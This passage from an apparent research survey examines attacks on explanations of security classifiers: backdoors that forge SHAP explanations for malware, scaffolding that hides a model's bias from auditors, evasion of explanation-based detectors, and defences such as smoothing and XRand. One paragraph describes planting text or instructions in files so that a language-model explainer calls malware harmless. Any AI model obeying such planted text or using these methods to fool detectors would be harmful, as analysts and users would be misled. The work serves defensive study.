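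Noppel and colleagues note that keeping the original explanation makes little sense for malware, since a benign verdict supported by malicious features would look suspicious. They instead used what they call a red-herring attack, in which the classifier labels malware benign and the explanation lists harmless features. They tested it on a neural network trained on Android apps from 2014 and evaluated on apps from 2015 and 2016, from a dataset of 129,728 apps. The trigger was a set of rare web addresses, which an app can contain without using. The target explanation was the ten features most common in harmless apps.

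| | Original model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, ordinary apps | 0.659 | 0.574 |
| Recall, ordinary apps | 0.700 | 0.810 |
| Malware with trigger that passes | – | 100% |
| Top ten features that match the target | – | 99.9% |

In one example, the detector's most important feature for a malicious app was originally the permission to draw windows over other apps. Adding the trigger changed this to the permission to check the network connection, which many harmless apps request.

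The backdoor left signs that a defender might detect. Noppel and colleagues write that the altered model leans towards benign verdicts, but its higher average recall and lower average precision indicate that it leans towards malicious verdicts on ordinary apps. By these averages, it flags about a third more apps than the original and raises about two-thirds more false alarms. A vendor that had the original model might notice the difference, but one that bought only the altered model would have nothing to compare it with. An analyst who checked the listed features against the app might also sometimes find a mismatch, because the explanations used gradients, which can highlight features that an app lacks.

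The false explanation is also less useful to an attacker than a reader might infer from the success rates. A benign verdict raises no alert, so normally nobody reads the explanation, and an ordinary backdoor would have hidden the malware just as well. The explanation matters only if someone investigates for another reason, such as a different product flagging the same app. The false explanation could then make the benign verdict look well founded and hide the trigger.

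This attacker has to run the training or replace the finished model. That requires far more control than Severi and colleagues' attack, in which the poisoner only contributes files and uses SHAP to choose the trigger. Noppel later developed an attack with two parts. Poisoned training data plants a backdoor that changes the verdict, and a separate small change to each input forges the explanation, so the attacker no longer has to train the false explanation into the model.

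### When the owner is the adversary

Slack and colleagues (2020) considered an owner who wants to hide how his model works. Their scaffolding attack exploits the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP send to the model. The owner adds a classifier that detects these inputs and sends them to an unbiased model built only to produce misleading explanations. Real inputs go to the biased model he wants to use.

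Suppose a vendor's detector flags every program that carries a rival company's signature. The rival's programs always contain eight other features, such as the company's name in the file's details. With an empty file as the baseline, SHAP gives the signature an attribution of 1 and everything else 0, so the bias is obvious. The vendor then adds a check for files that have only some of the nine features, which can't be real programs. The detector flags these files only if they are compressed.

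This doesn't change the verdict on any real program. But for a compressed program from the rival, SHAP now gives compression an attribution of 0.8 and each of the nine features about 0.02. SHAP averages over every order in which the features could appear. Compression gets the credit whenever it comes after at least one of the nine and before the last of them, which is eight of its ten possible positions. An auditor who reads the explanation would conclude that the detector flags programs for being compressed. The auditor could still discover the bias without an explainer by submitting real programs from the rival and similar ones from other companies.

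Mia and Pritom tested scaffolding on security data, with simple models that used between 8 and 29 features. For fraudulent online shops, they tried to hide the model's use of one feature, whether the shop's domain was new. LIME always ranked this feature third before the attack, but did not rank it in the top five afterwards. SHAP ranked it first more than 60 per cent of the time before the attack and usually ranked it lower afterwards. The disguise has a drawback for the model's owner, because the second classifier makes mistakes. On the intrusion data, it misclassified 256 real test records as artificial, so the biased model had no effect on them.

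### Results for six attacks

Scaffolding and Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack are two of the six that Mia and Pritom compared. All six were meant to preserve the verdict.

| Attack | What it alters | Who could carry it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling | The scores of closely ranked inputs | An auditor | Hid the feature in one variant; two other variants failed in the phishing example |
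| Scaffolding | The system around the model | An auditor | Hid or demoted the feature |
| Makrut | The model's parameters | An auditor | Reduced the feature's LIME importance from 0.35 to 0.14 on intrusion data |
| Biased sampling | The reference data for SHAP | An auditor | Weaker, and inconsistent across versions of SHAP |
| Data poisoning | The explained input, despite the name | Anyone | Barely changed the ranking |
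| Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack | The explained input | Anyone | 8% success on one dataset, none on three |

"Auditor" is Mia and Pritom's term for someone with partial access to the system, though an owner could carry out the same attacks. They call the first four attacks, which require a privileged position, highly effective. The last two, which any malware author could attempt, did almost nothing. There were few features, and these two attacks could change only the numerical ones, so an outsider had little room to shift an explanation without affecting the verdict. Detectors with thousands of features might be easier targets, but the study didn't include any.

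Some of the results described as "highly effective" are modest. The Makrut attack was meant to hide one feature, whether there had been any failed logins, but afterwards that feature was still the third most important for detecting intrusions. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also fell from 82.1 to 76.9 per cent. All four successful attacks come from research on fairness, where a model's owner hides its use of something like race. A security vendor has less obvious reason to hide that its phishing detector looks for HTTPS, although it might want to conceal a crude shortcut from a customer who is testing the product.

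Biased sampling requires the least interference. The attacker leaves the model and the input unchanged and chooses the files that SHAP compares the input with. In the earlier example, comparing the toy sample with known malware instead of all files put D at the top of the list in place of A.

### Conflicting definitions of robustness

A defender would like a guarantee that small changes to an input can't change its explanation much. Noppel and Wressnegger collect the definitions that researchers have proposed and find that different groups use the same name for different conditions. A common one is

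$$d(x,x')\le\delta\ \text{ and }\ F(x)=F(x')\;\Rightarrow\;d_E\bigl(h(x),h(x')\bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

The condition requires nearby inputs with the same verdict $F$ to have similar explanations $h$. This protects against an attacker who keeps the verdict but changes the explanation, but it doesn't limit one who changes both.

The defender could drop the condition about the verdict and require similar explanations for all nearby inputs. This would stop many dual attacks but help the explanation-preserving attacker, whose altered input would automatically keep its old explanation. Requiring the explanation to change whenever the verdict does would stop that attacker but help one who wants a new verdict and will accept any new explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that protecting against one kind of attacker can conflict with protecting against another.

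Even a suitable guarantee may be too narrow for malware, because it covers only inputs within a distance $\delta$ of the original, and a malware author can make any changes that leave the program working. Three of the toy sample's four features had to change for it to pass.

### A correct verdict with a harmless-looking reason

Suppose a detector correctly flags a malicious file, but the explanation lists only harmless-looking features, so the analyst closes the alert as a false alarm. The usual measures of evasion would count this as a success for the detector, even though the result for the attacker is the same as a benign verdict. This can happen only where a person reviews the alert and can overrule it, since a product that automatically deletes flagged files will do so whatever the explanation shows.

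This can happen even when every number in the explanation is correct. The toy detector gives the malicious sample a logit of 2.5 with either set of reference files. If the vendor's system uses known malware as the reference, the analyst sees D at the top, and D might be something as ordinary as internet access. The list doesn't show why the file looks malicious. One clue is the base value, which rises from −0.75 to 1.7 and shows that the average reference file already counts as malicious. This is an explanation-aware attack if someone chose those files to mislead, but not if an engineer chose them for convenience, and the analyst sees the same list in both cases.

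It is uncertain whether a false explanation would mislead analysts. Mia and Pritom warn that a manipulated explanation could lead an analyst to treat a malicious item as benign, but they also cite research by Papenmeier and colleagues, which they read as showing that users rely more on a model's accuracy than on its explanations. In that case, an analyst might trust the malicious verdict and ignore the odd explanation. But false alarms are common in some settings. The original Android model that Noppel and colleagues used had a precision of 0.659, so about one in three flagged apps was harmless, and an analyst using it would have good reason to take a harmless-looking explanation seriously.

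In the experiments on ADV², explanation-aware backdoors and the six attacks, researchers measured how far heat maps or feature rankings moved, but not whether analysts made different decisions. A direct test would randomly assign analysts to see real alerts with a true explanation, a forged one or none, and count how many correct alerts each group closed. If analysts with forged explanations close more correct alerts than analysts who see only the verdict, the explanation has made the product less safe against this attacker. If they do worse only than analysts with true explanations, the forgery has just removed the benefit of having an explanation.

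Explanations written by a language model may be easier to forge. A model that reads a file to describe it also reads any text the attacker has put there, which can include claims that the program is harmless or instructions to the model. This text needn't affect how the program runs, so the attacker avoids the main difficulty of altering a working file, and doesn't need gradients or access to the detector. If a separate classifier produces the verdict, the verdict may remain correct even when the written explanation describes the file as a routine administrative tool. Tools that describe a file from its contents alone, as VirusTotal's Code Insight did at launch, are in principle vulnerable to this attack. A model that sees only the classifier's attributions reads less of the attacker's text, but the attributions can still include some of it in names and strings taken from the file.

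## Explanations as evidence that an attack is under way

Most attackers want only a wrong verdict and don't try to control the explanation that comes with it, so a defender might notice an attack because the explanation looks odd. Researchers have tried this in three ways: looking for unusual attributions on individual inputs, looking for attributions that point to a backdoor's trigger, and working out which changes made a known evasion succeed.

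Using explanations to detect evasion would add a lot of computation, because a successful evasion produces a benign verdict and the vendor would have to explain every file that passes. One simple method removes each feature in turn and reruns the classifier. With EMBER's 2,351 features, that takes 2,352 runs per file, or about 2.4 billion runs for a million files.

### Unusual attributions

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used that simple method, called leave-one-out, to detect adversarial images. (They are a different group from the one behind *Jigsaw Puzzle*.) The attribution of feature $i$ is

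$$\phi_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of the class the model chose and $x_{(i)}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to a reference value such as zero. The attributions of adversarial images were usually more spread out than those of natural ones. The researchers suspect that attacks push images into an unstable region close to the decision boundary.

The same thing happens with the toy detector. In this table, "spread" is the largest attribution minus the smallest.

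| File | Verdict | A | B | C | D | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless file (0,0,1,0) | benign | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Original malware (1,1,0,1) | malicious | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Altered malware (1,0,1,0) | benign | −0.30 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.55 |

The altered malware stands out because A still counts strongly against a benign verdict while C keeps the verdict benign. But a legitimate encryption tool with the same features would have identical attributions.

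Spread alone works poorly when an attacker pushes an input so far past the boundary that the model is confidently wrong. ML-LOO therefore also measures the spread of attributions for neurons in the network's middle layers, and combines the measurements with logistic regression. For each attack, the researchers trained it on 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 natural images and tested it on another 1,000 of each. The table gives the results for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The last three columns show the share of adversarial images caught when the check wrongly flags 1, 5 or 10 per cent of natural ones.

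| Images | Classifier | AUC | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% | 88% |

A defender who could tolerate only 1 per cent false alarms would catch 7 per cent of the attacks, despite the high AUC of 0.958.

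*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a related check, which tests whether the verdict changes when the few features with the highest attributions are hidden. The verdict tends to change for adversarial inputs but not for natural ones. In the toy example, hiding C changes the altered malware's verdict back to malicious, while the ordinary harmless file is still classified as benign.

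In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) trained a neural network to recognise the explanations of adversarial images. They computed SHAP values for the neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer instead of for pixels. With 64 neurons and ten classes, this gave a signature of 640 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image. They reasoned that an attack changes fragile features but not sturdier ones. In one example, a picture of a car, altered so that the classifier labelled it a cat, had a signature that mixed parts of the usual car and cat patterns.

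The signature detector reached an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits. When Fidel and colleagues left each type of attack out of the training data in turn and tested on it, the AUCs were 0.965 and 0.973. The detector had therefore learned something common to many attacks, though all of them targeted only the classifier.

SHAP's part in this success is less clear. The step from the second-to-last layer to the class scores is linear, so if SHAP explains those scores, each number in the signature is

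$$\phi_{jc} = w_{jc}\,(a_j - \mu_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $\mu_j$ its average, and $w_{jc}$ its weight for class $c$. The 640 SHAP values are then just 64 activations, shifted and rescaled ten times. Even if SHAP explains the final probabilities, it can't add information that the activations lack. It may arrange the information more usefully, but Fidel and colleagues didn't train the same detector on the activations alone to find out.

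All these experiments used images. In 2021 Tcydenova and colleagues applied the idea to intrusion detection, using LIME. Attacks could be harder to detect this way in security data, because a malware author can add a few features that are common in legitimate software instead of making many tiny changes, and the resulting explanation may look ordinary.

### Attributions that point to a trigger

Suppose an attacker has poisoned the toy detector so that it gives a fifth feature, T, a weight of −4. Almost no ordinary file has T, so its average value is close to zero. Adding T to the malicious sample lowers the logit from 2.5 to −1.5, and the detector classifies it as benign. T's SHAP attribution is about −4.0, compared with 1.6 for A, so T makes up 55 per cent of the total absolute attribution.

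SentiNet and NeuronInspect, two early methods for image classifiers, look for this kind of concentration. A defender who finds a suspicious pattern can test it by copying it to other inputs, as SentiNet does with regions of images. If T makes other malware pass too, it is probably a trigger, or at least a serious weakness.

In files without the trigger, T's attribution is almost zero, so an engineer who reviews the toy detector's explanations on clean data would see nothing wrong. The attacker can also spread the trigger across many features. If 17 features share T's effect equally, each has an attribution of about −0.24, which is smaller in magnitude than any of the four original attributions. Unlike a small patch on an image, 17 fields scattered through a file don't form one visible spot.

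Attributions can also help defenders search the training data by showing which features to examine. But Severi and colleagues' Combined triggers evaded Isolation Forest even when the search was narrowed this way. An attacker who controls training can also build a backdoor that falsifies the model's explanation, as Noppel and colleagues did.

The defender also has to recognise the trigger in an explanation. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations may fail to reveal a flaw that the user isn't already looking for. An engineer who suspects the trigger will check it and find the problem, but one who doesn't may see a benign verdict supported by, for example, an unusual compiler version and think that the detector has learned a useful fact about legitimate software.

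Nadeem and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a tutorial on finding spurious features in a network attack detector. The tutorial includes cases where explanations help the designer and cases where they could mislead him. Few researchers have checked what people do with explanations. Of the studies in Nadeem and colleagues' survey that needed a user study, only 14 per cent had one.

### Diagnosing a known evasion

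*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) starts with inputs already known to be adversarial. It compares the features the attacker changed with the explanation of the classifier's verdict on the altered input. For malware, a change helped the attacker if the altered feature now counts towards benign, and hurt the attacker if it counts towards malicious. In the toy evasion, SHAP gives all three changed features negative attributions, which count towards benign, so every change helped.

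The tests used two sets of Windows programs. CuckooTrace contains 40,000 programs described by 1,549 yes/no features of their behaviour, and EMBER uses static features. The attack added or increased features until the verdict changed, regardless of which way each feature pushed the score. LIME then generated explanations of the results.

| Data | Model | Accuracy after attack | Samples where most changes helped | Changes that worked against the attacker | Accuracy after guided attack |
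|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | Neural network | 6.1% | 34.6% | 33.0% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 21.8% | 35.0% | 38.9% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 18.6% | 36.1% | 60.7% | 0% |
| CuckooTrace | Decision tree | 7.8% | 66.9% | 37.9% | 1.4% |
| CuckooTrace | Extra trees | 16.3% | 33.4% | 54.6% | 0% |
| EMBER | LightGBM | 56.1% | 95.0% | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 12.1% | 96.7% | 4.9% | 11.7% |

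Against the random forest, about 61 per cent of the changes counted towards a malicious classification, although most samples evaded it. Amich and Eshete conclude that an overall evasion rate can hide a crude attack. That is plausible for logistic regression, where a feature always pushes the score in the same direction. For the forest, LIME may have described the model badly, a limitation they acknowledge. For LightGBM, the fourth column must also cover only successful evasions, since the model still classified 56 per cent of the altered samples correctly.

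The last column comes from a second attack, which used LIME to avoid changes that would work against the attacker. Across all eight models, including one for handwritten digits, accuracy fell by another 13.4 percentage points on average. This comes closer than most evasion experiments to measuring marginal leakage, because the two attacks differ mainly in whether they use an explanation. But the unguided attack is a weak baseline, and the researchers altered vectors rather than working programs.

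The diagnosis requires a list of the altered features, so a defender needs both the original file and the altered one. Defenders may have both after an internal test, or after an incident that turns up several versions of the same malware. The method can then suggest which features made the evasion possible, but it can't detect an evasion nobody has noticed.

### The July 2026 drift study

A newer study, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026), comes closer to the conditions of security products. It measures how far SHAP attributions move, or "drift", when an attacker alters inputs to phishing and intrusion detectors.

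They used four datasets:

- 10,000 phishing and legitimate web pages, with 48 features.
- UNSW-NB15, with 82,332 network records and 43 features.
- NF-ToN-IoT, from which they sampled 40,000 flows with ten features.
- HIKARI-2021, from which they sampled 20,000 flows of encrypted traffic with 83 features.

The models were a small neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence like LightGBM. The researchers attacked the neural network with FGSM and PGD on the first two datasets. For the tree models they used three attacks that don't need gradients. ZOO estimates a gradient by changing each feature slightly. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error. HopSkipJump searches for the decision boundary using only the model's predicted labels. Each attack could change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

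The Robustness Index (RI) is the model's average accuracy as the permitted change grows from zero to that limit. The Explainability Stability Index (ESI) does something similar for explanations:

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

$\bar D(\varepsilon)$ is the average absolute change in an attribution when the attacker can move each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. The ESI values below come from ZOO.

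| Dataset | Model | Normal accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, Square | RI, HopSkipJump | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.287 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.214 |
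| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 | 0.056 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives different values for several of these entries. For the random forest under ZOO on UNSW-NB15, for example, its text has 0.949 instead of 0.806.)

XGBoost seems almost immune to ZOO but does badly against Square Attack. Its score changes only when a feature crosses one of the trees' split points, so ZOO's small test changes usually have no effect. The attack then moves in a roughly random direction. Rajhans and Khawarey report that these failed attacks still caused substantial drift. They warn that an attack too weak to change a verdict could mislead an analyst who relies on the explanation.

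The ESI doesn't measure how large the drift was, because the formula divides drift by its own maximum. A detector whose attributions move by a tiny amount at the smallest $\varepsilon$ and then stay there scores close to 0. A second detector whose drift grows steadily until it is enormous scores 0.5, so the index ranks the second detector as more stable. If drift never falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, the lowest possible score on the study's grid of ten values is about 0.056, which is XGBoost's score on HIKARI-2021. That score means that all of XGBoost's drift happened at the smallest $\varepsilon$ tested, whether the drift was large or small.

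The researchers acknowledge this limitation, which also affected their own results. Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost scored as more stable than the random forest, although its attributions moved about ten times as far. That comparison is rough because SHAP explained XGBoost in logits and the forest in probabilities. The forest's higher ESI under ZOO also wasn't always reliable. In repeat runs with five random seeds, the forest scored higher all five times on UNSW-NB15 but only three times on NF-ToN-IoT.

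The study also measured the neural network's accuracy and drift under attack, although the network has no ESI. FGSM reduced its average accuracy from 0.857 to 0.610 on phishing and from 0.774 to 0.692 on UNSW-NB15. PGD did less damage, which the researchers attributed to too small a step size. Drift was greatest in the features to which the network's score was most sensitive. On UNSW-NB15 these included a time-to-live value, the same kind of feature that Mangiacapre and colleagues exploited on another dataset. The study reports accuracy but not drift for HopSkipJump.

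None of the attacks had to produce web pages or traffic that could really exist. For example, moving a yes/no feature by 0.3 standard deviations gives it a value that no real page can have. Real attackers might therefore cause less drift, or different drift.

Drift is hard to use for detection mainly because it compares an altered input with its original, and the defender normally has only the altered one. In the toy example, the altered file's SHAP attributions differ by an average of 0.75 from those of the original malware, but by only 0.5 from those of the ordinary harmless file. A defender needs to know whether an explanation is unusual among unaltered files, and Rajhans and Khawarey don't test this. They built no attack detector and report no detection or false-alarm rates.

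### False alarms

Even a good check can be useless if attacks are rare. As an illustration, suppose 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a check catches 95 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest inputs. Out of a million inputs:

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, fewer than 1 in 100. For half the alarms to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 benign inputs. In ML-LOO's worst result in the earlier table, it caught 7 per cent of attacks at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. At those rates, about 1 in 1,400 alarms would be correct.

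Laboratory tests hide this problem because they usually contain similar numbers of adversarial and natural inputs. If the numbers were equal, 99 per cent of the same check's alarms would be correct. The test sets are also too small to measure the false-alarm rates a vendor would need. ML-LOO's tests used 1,000 natural images, so the lowest false-alarm rate above zero they could measure was 1 in 1,000.

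Random variation in the explanations could add more false alarms. LIME and many versions of SHAP use random samples, so they can explain the same file slightly differently each time. Amich and Eshete ran SHAP 100 times on one handwritten digit and found an average difference of about 1 per cent. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building the explanation into the classifier, which then always explains the same input the same way. This removes one source of noise, but honest files would still differ.

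A vendor could make a larger share of the check's alarms correct by checking only suspicious files on machines where another product has already raised an alarm. Perhaps 1 in 20 of those files is adversarial, in which case 83 per cent of the same check's alarms would be correct. The check would also need much less computation, but it would miss attacks that no other product had detected.

### Attackers who know about the check

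An attacker who learns that a vendor checks explanations will try to pass that check as well as fool the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three tests of a defence by what the attacker knows. In a zero-knowledge test, the attacker doesn't know that the defence exists, and they argue that any defence should pass this test. In a limited-knowledge test, the attacker knows about the defence but doesn't have the trained model, so he designs his attack on a substitute. In a perfect-knowledge test, he has access to the detector and designs an attack to fool both it and the classifier. An attack designed around a particular defence is called adaptive.

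Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks for future work. They point out that the attacker can't easily follow the gradient of SHAP values, but this may be weak protection. ADV² got around a similar obstacle for gradient maps. An attacker could also use a gradient-free search, such as Square Attack.

Two studies of images did test adaptive attacks. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) reports that its detector still worked against an attacker who knew the strategy but not the model. An attacker with access to the detector could succeed with Carlini and Wagner's method, but not with FGSM. *PASA* (2024) attacks its own check, which measures how sensitive a prediction and its attributions are. The attack produced adversarial images with scores and attributions similar to those of natural images, and the AUC of every detection method tested fell considerably.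 *PASA* still argues that some difference remains, because keeping the wrong label conflicts with imitating a natural explanation.

An adaptive attacker doesn't have to imitate any particular explanation. If $s$ is the check's suspicion score and $t$ its threshold, he needs an input $x'$ that meets three conditions:

$$f(x') = \text{benign}, \qquad s(x') < t, \qquad x' \text{ still works and does harm}$$

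The toy attacker can't manage this if the check flags any spread above 0.5, because the only variant that keeps A and passes the classifier has a spread of 0.55. The check would stop the attack, but it would also flag legitimate encryption tools with the same features. With thousands of features, an attacker would probably have many evasions to choose from and would need only one that looks ordinary.

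A convincing test on a security detector would give the attacker full knowledge of the check and let him search for inputs that evade it. An attempt would count as a success only if it produced working malware or attack traffic that passed both the classifier and the check. The researchers would set the threshold on a large, recent collection of benign files, at a false-alarm rate that a vendor could accept. They should also run the same test with a check that uses the features or activations directly, to see whether the explanation adds anything.

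None of the studies described here reports such a test on a security detector. Rajhans and Khawarey's experiment could be a starting point, because their code is public and Square Attack already works on their tree models. Someone could add a check on the SHAP values, let the attack lower the check's suspicion score as well as the detector's malicious score, and count how many altered inputs get past both. Turning those inputs into real web pages and traffic would still be the harder job.

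## Hardening and rationing explanations

A vendor who publishes explanations has to harden them, so that they are more difficult to falsify, and ration them, so that accurate ones are less useful to attackers. Rationing can mean removing detail, adding noise, or limiting who gets an explanation, when, and how often. Hardening and rationing can conflict, because an explanation that is more difficult to falsify is also more reliable for an attacker planning an evasion.

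### Making explanations harder to falsify

Smoothing averages the explanations of many slightly altered copies of an input, so an attacker needs most of those copies to have misleading explanations, not just the original input. It takes more computing time and makes explanations less detailed. With 50 copies, the leave-one-out method would need about 118,000 runs of an EMBER classifier to explain one file. Smoothing also doesn't protect against an owner who uses scaffolding, because it sends the model more of the artificial inputs that scaffolding is built to recognise.

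Smoothing does not reliably protect private data either. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify a CIFAR-10 classifier's training images from its explanations alone. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it identified 5.2 per cent of the training images from plain gradient maps and 10.4 per cent from smoothed ones.

A vendor can also run several explainers and look for disagreement, because an input built to fool one often fails to fool another. But showing customers all the results reveals more about the model. If the toy service returned both SHAP and LIME for the malicious sample, the attacker would see a SHAP value of 1.6 and a LIME value of 2.0 for A. The LIME value is A's weight, and A's average is 1 − 1.6/2.0 = 0.2. He could do the same for B and D, leaving C's weight as the only one he can't calculate. With SHAP alone, he needed a second file. The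 vendor can avoid this by comparing the explainers internally and releasing only one result.

Robust training penalises a model, or a trainable explainer, when similar inputs get very different explanations. It may reduce accuracy somewhat, and it protects only against small changes to the input. It may also help an attacker trying to evade the detector, because an explanation that barely changes between variants stays useful for longer.

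### What each measure protects

Oksuz and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should name the asset it protects and the acquisition path it closes. The table lists both for the main defences.

| Measure | What it mainly protects | Acquisition path | What the honest user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, several explainers, robust training | The accuracy of what the analyst reads | None directly | Speed, detail or some accuracy |
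| Coarser content | The model, and sometimes the detector against evasion | Target-released, secondary disclosure | Precision |
| Noise | Whatever the noise was designed to hide | Target-released, secondary disclosure | A correct ranking |
| Private training | Training records | Target-released, released global artifact | Accuracy |
| Fewer recipients | The model, training data and explained files | Target-released, secondary disclosure | Outsiders get no reasons |
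| Short retention, encryption and access logs | Explained files | Secondary disclosure | Old cases to compare with |
| Delay | The current detector against evasion | Target-released | Help during an incident |
| Query limits | The model | Target-released | Explanations on busy days |

Private training is the only one with a general mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one training record barely changes the probability of any result:

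$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

$D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, $M$ is the training procedure, and $S$ is any set of results. The privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, gives stronger protection when it is smaller, and $\delta$ allows for a small chance of failure. If the model meets this condition, an explanation computed only from the model meets it too.

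That guarantee doesn't cover the file being explained, which usually wasn't in the training data, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. Oksuz and colleagues also point out that it may not cover reference data. The toy detector's averages revealed the contents of a customer's file that the vendor had added to the reference set, and private training would not have prevented this.

Coarser content sounds simpler, but the effect depends on which details the vendor removes. For the toy sample, the possibilities include these:

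| What the service releases | What it reveals about the weights | Submissions needed to evade | Features it reveals to someone with a copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four attributions | Exact values after two files | 1 | All four |
| A red or blue bar for each feature | Signs only | 1 | All four |
| The two largest, as "strong" or "moderate" | Signs of A and B | 2.5 on average | A and B |
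| The largest only | Sign of A | 4 on average | A |

The last column matters when someone steals a report about another person's file. Replacing numbers with coloured bars makes the model harder to copy but doesn't help against evasion, because the attacker needs only the signs. Leaving features out works better. If the list shows only A and B, the attacker knows to remove B but has to guess about C and D, which leaves four versions to try. If it shows only A, the attacker is no better off than with just a label.

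### XRand

*XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence against the SHAP-guided backdoors described earlier, for cases where the attacker gets SHAP values from the service's replies. The defence disguises which features push most strongly towards a benign classification, so that the attacker builds the trigger from the wrong ones.

It uses randomized response, a survey technique from 1965 for asking embarrassing questions. Suppose each person gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. Someone whose true answer is yes is then three times as likely to say yes as someone whose true answer is no, so one reply is only weak evidence of the true answer. This satisfies local differential privacy with $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. "Local" means that people randomize their own answers before sending them, so they don't have to trust the recipient.

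In XRand's first step, the vendor adds up the SHAP values over its own training files and ranks the features by how strongly they push towards benign. For each of the top $k$ features, it makes a random choice. It keeps the feature in place with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+\tau-1}$$

and otherwise swaps it with one of the $\tau$ features ranked just below the top $k$. Swaps that would do less harm to the explanation are more likely. The vendor measures harm by how much worse the altered explanation, treated as a small linear model, predicts the detector's outputs near each file.

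In the second step, the vendor computes the ordinary SHAP explanation for each submitted file. It then changes the values just enough to put the swapped features in their new order, while losing as little accuracy as possible. An attacker who adds up these explanations gets the false ranking.

The privacy budget determines how large $\beta$ can be, and so how often a top feature stays in place. Nguyen and colleagues prove that each feature has a budget of $\varepsilon_i$ if

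$$\beta\;\le\;\varepsilon_i+\ln(\tau-1)+\ln\bigl(\min_j q_j\bigr)$$

where $q_j$ is the probability of choosing feature $j$ as the partner when a swap takes place. The total budget $\varepsilon$ is the sum over the top $k$ features. Their experiments used $\tau = 50$ and set $k$ to the size of the trigger, which was 10 for LightGBM. If those ten features share the budget equally, these are the highest chances of staying in place that the theorem allows:

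| Total $\varepsilon$ | Chance that a top feature stays | Expected number of the ten that stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 5.2% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 12.9% | 1.3 |
| 50 | 74.8% | 7.5 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 10.0 |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend values from 0.1 to 10. Judging by the table, the defence seems to work across this wide range because XRand moves nearly every top feature throughout it. The real trade-off between privacy and accuracy comes at much higher values.

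With 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, XRand at $\varepsilon = 1$ cut the attack's success rate against LightGBM from 77.8 to 10.2 per cent. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the success rate was 5.3 per cent against EmberNN, 9.6 per cent against a PDF detector and 7 per cent against an Android detector.

To check whether the explanations were still accurate, the researchers deleted the top 20 per cent of features in each explanation and measured how far the detector's score moved. At $\varepsilon$ of 1 and 10, the results were close to those for ordinary SHAP. But 20 per cent of EMBER's 2,351 features is 470, and XRand swaps at most ten pairs. The deleted set would be almost the same with or without the defence, so the test could hardly have detected a loss of accuracy. XRand changes the first few features on the list, which are the ones people usually read.

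An analyst reading a malicious verdict may still lose little, because XRand alters features that push towards benign and the analyst mostly wants to know what looked malicious. It's a bigger problem for an engineer looking for a backdoor, because a backdoor's trigger pushes strongly towards benign and XRand could hide it. The vendor's engineers should therefore work from the unaltered explanations.

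An attacker who knows about XRand can still narrow 2,351 features to 60, because all the swaps take place within the top 60, although a random choice of ten from those would include fewer than two of the real top ten on average. The poisoning experiments also showed that he may not need the vendor's explanations at all.

### Averaging away the noise

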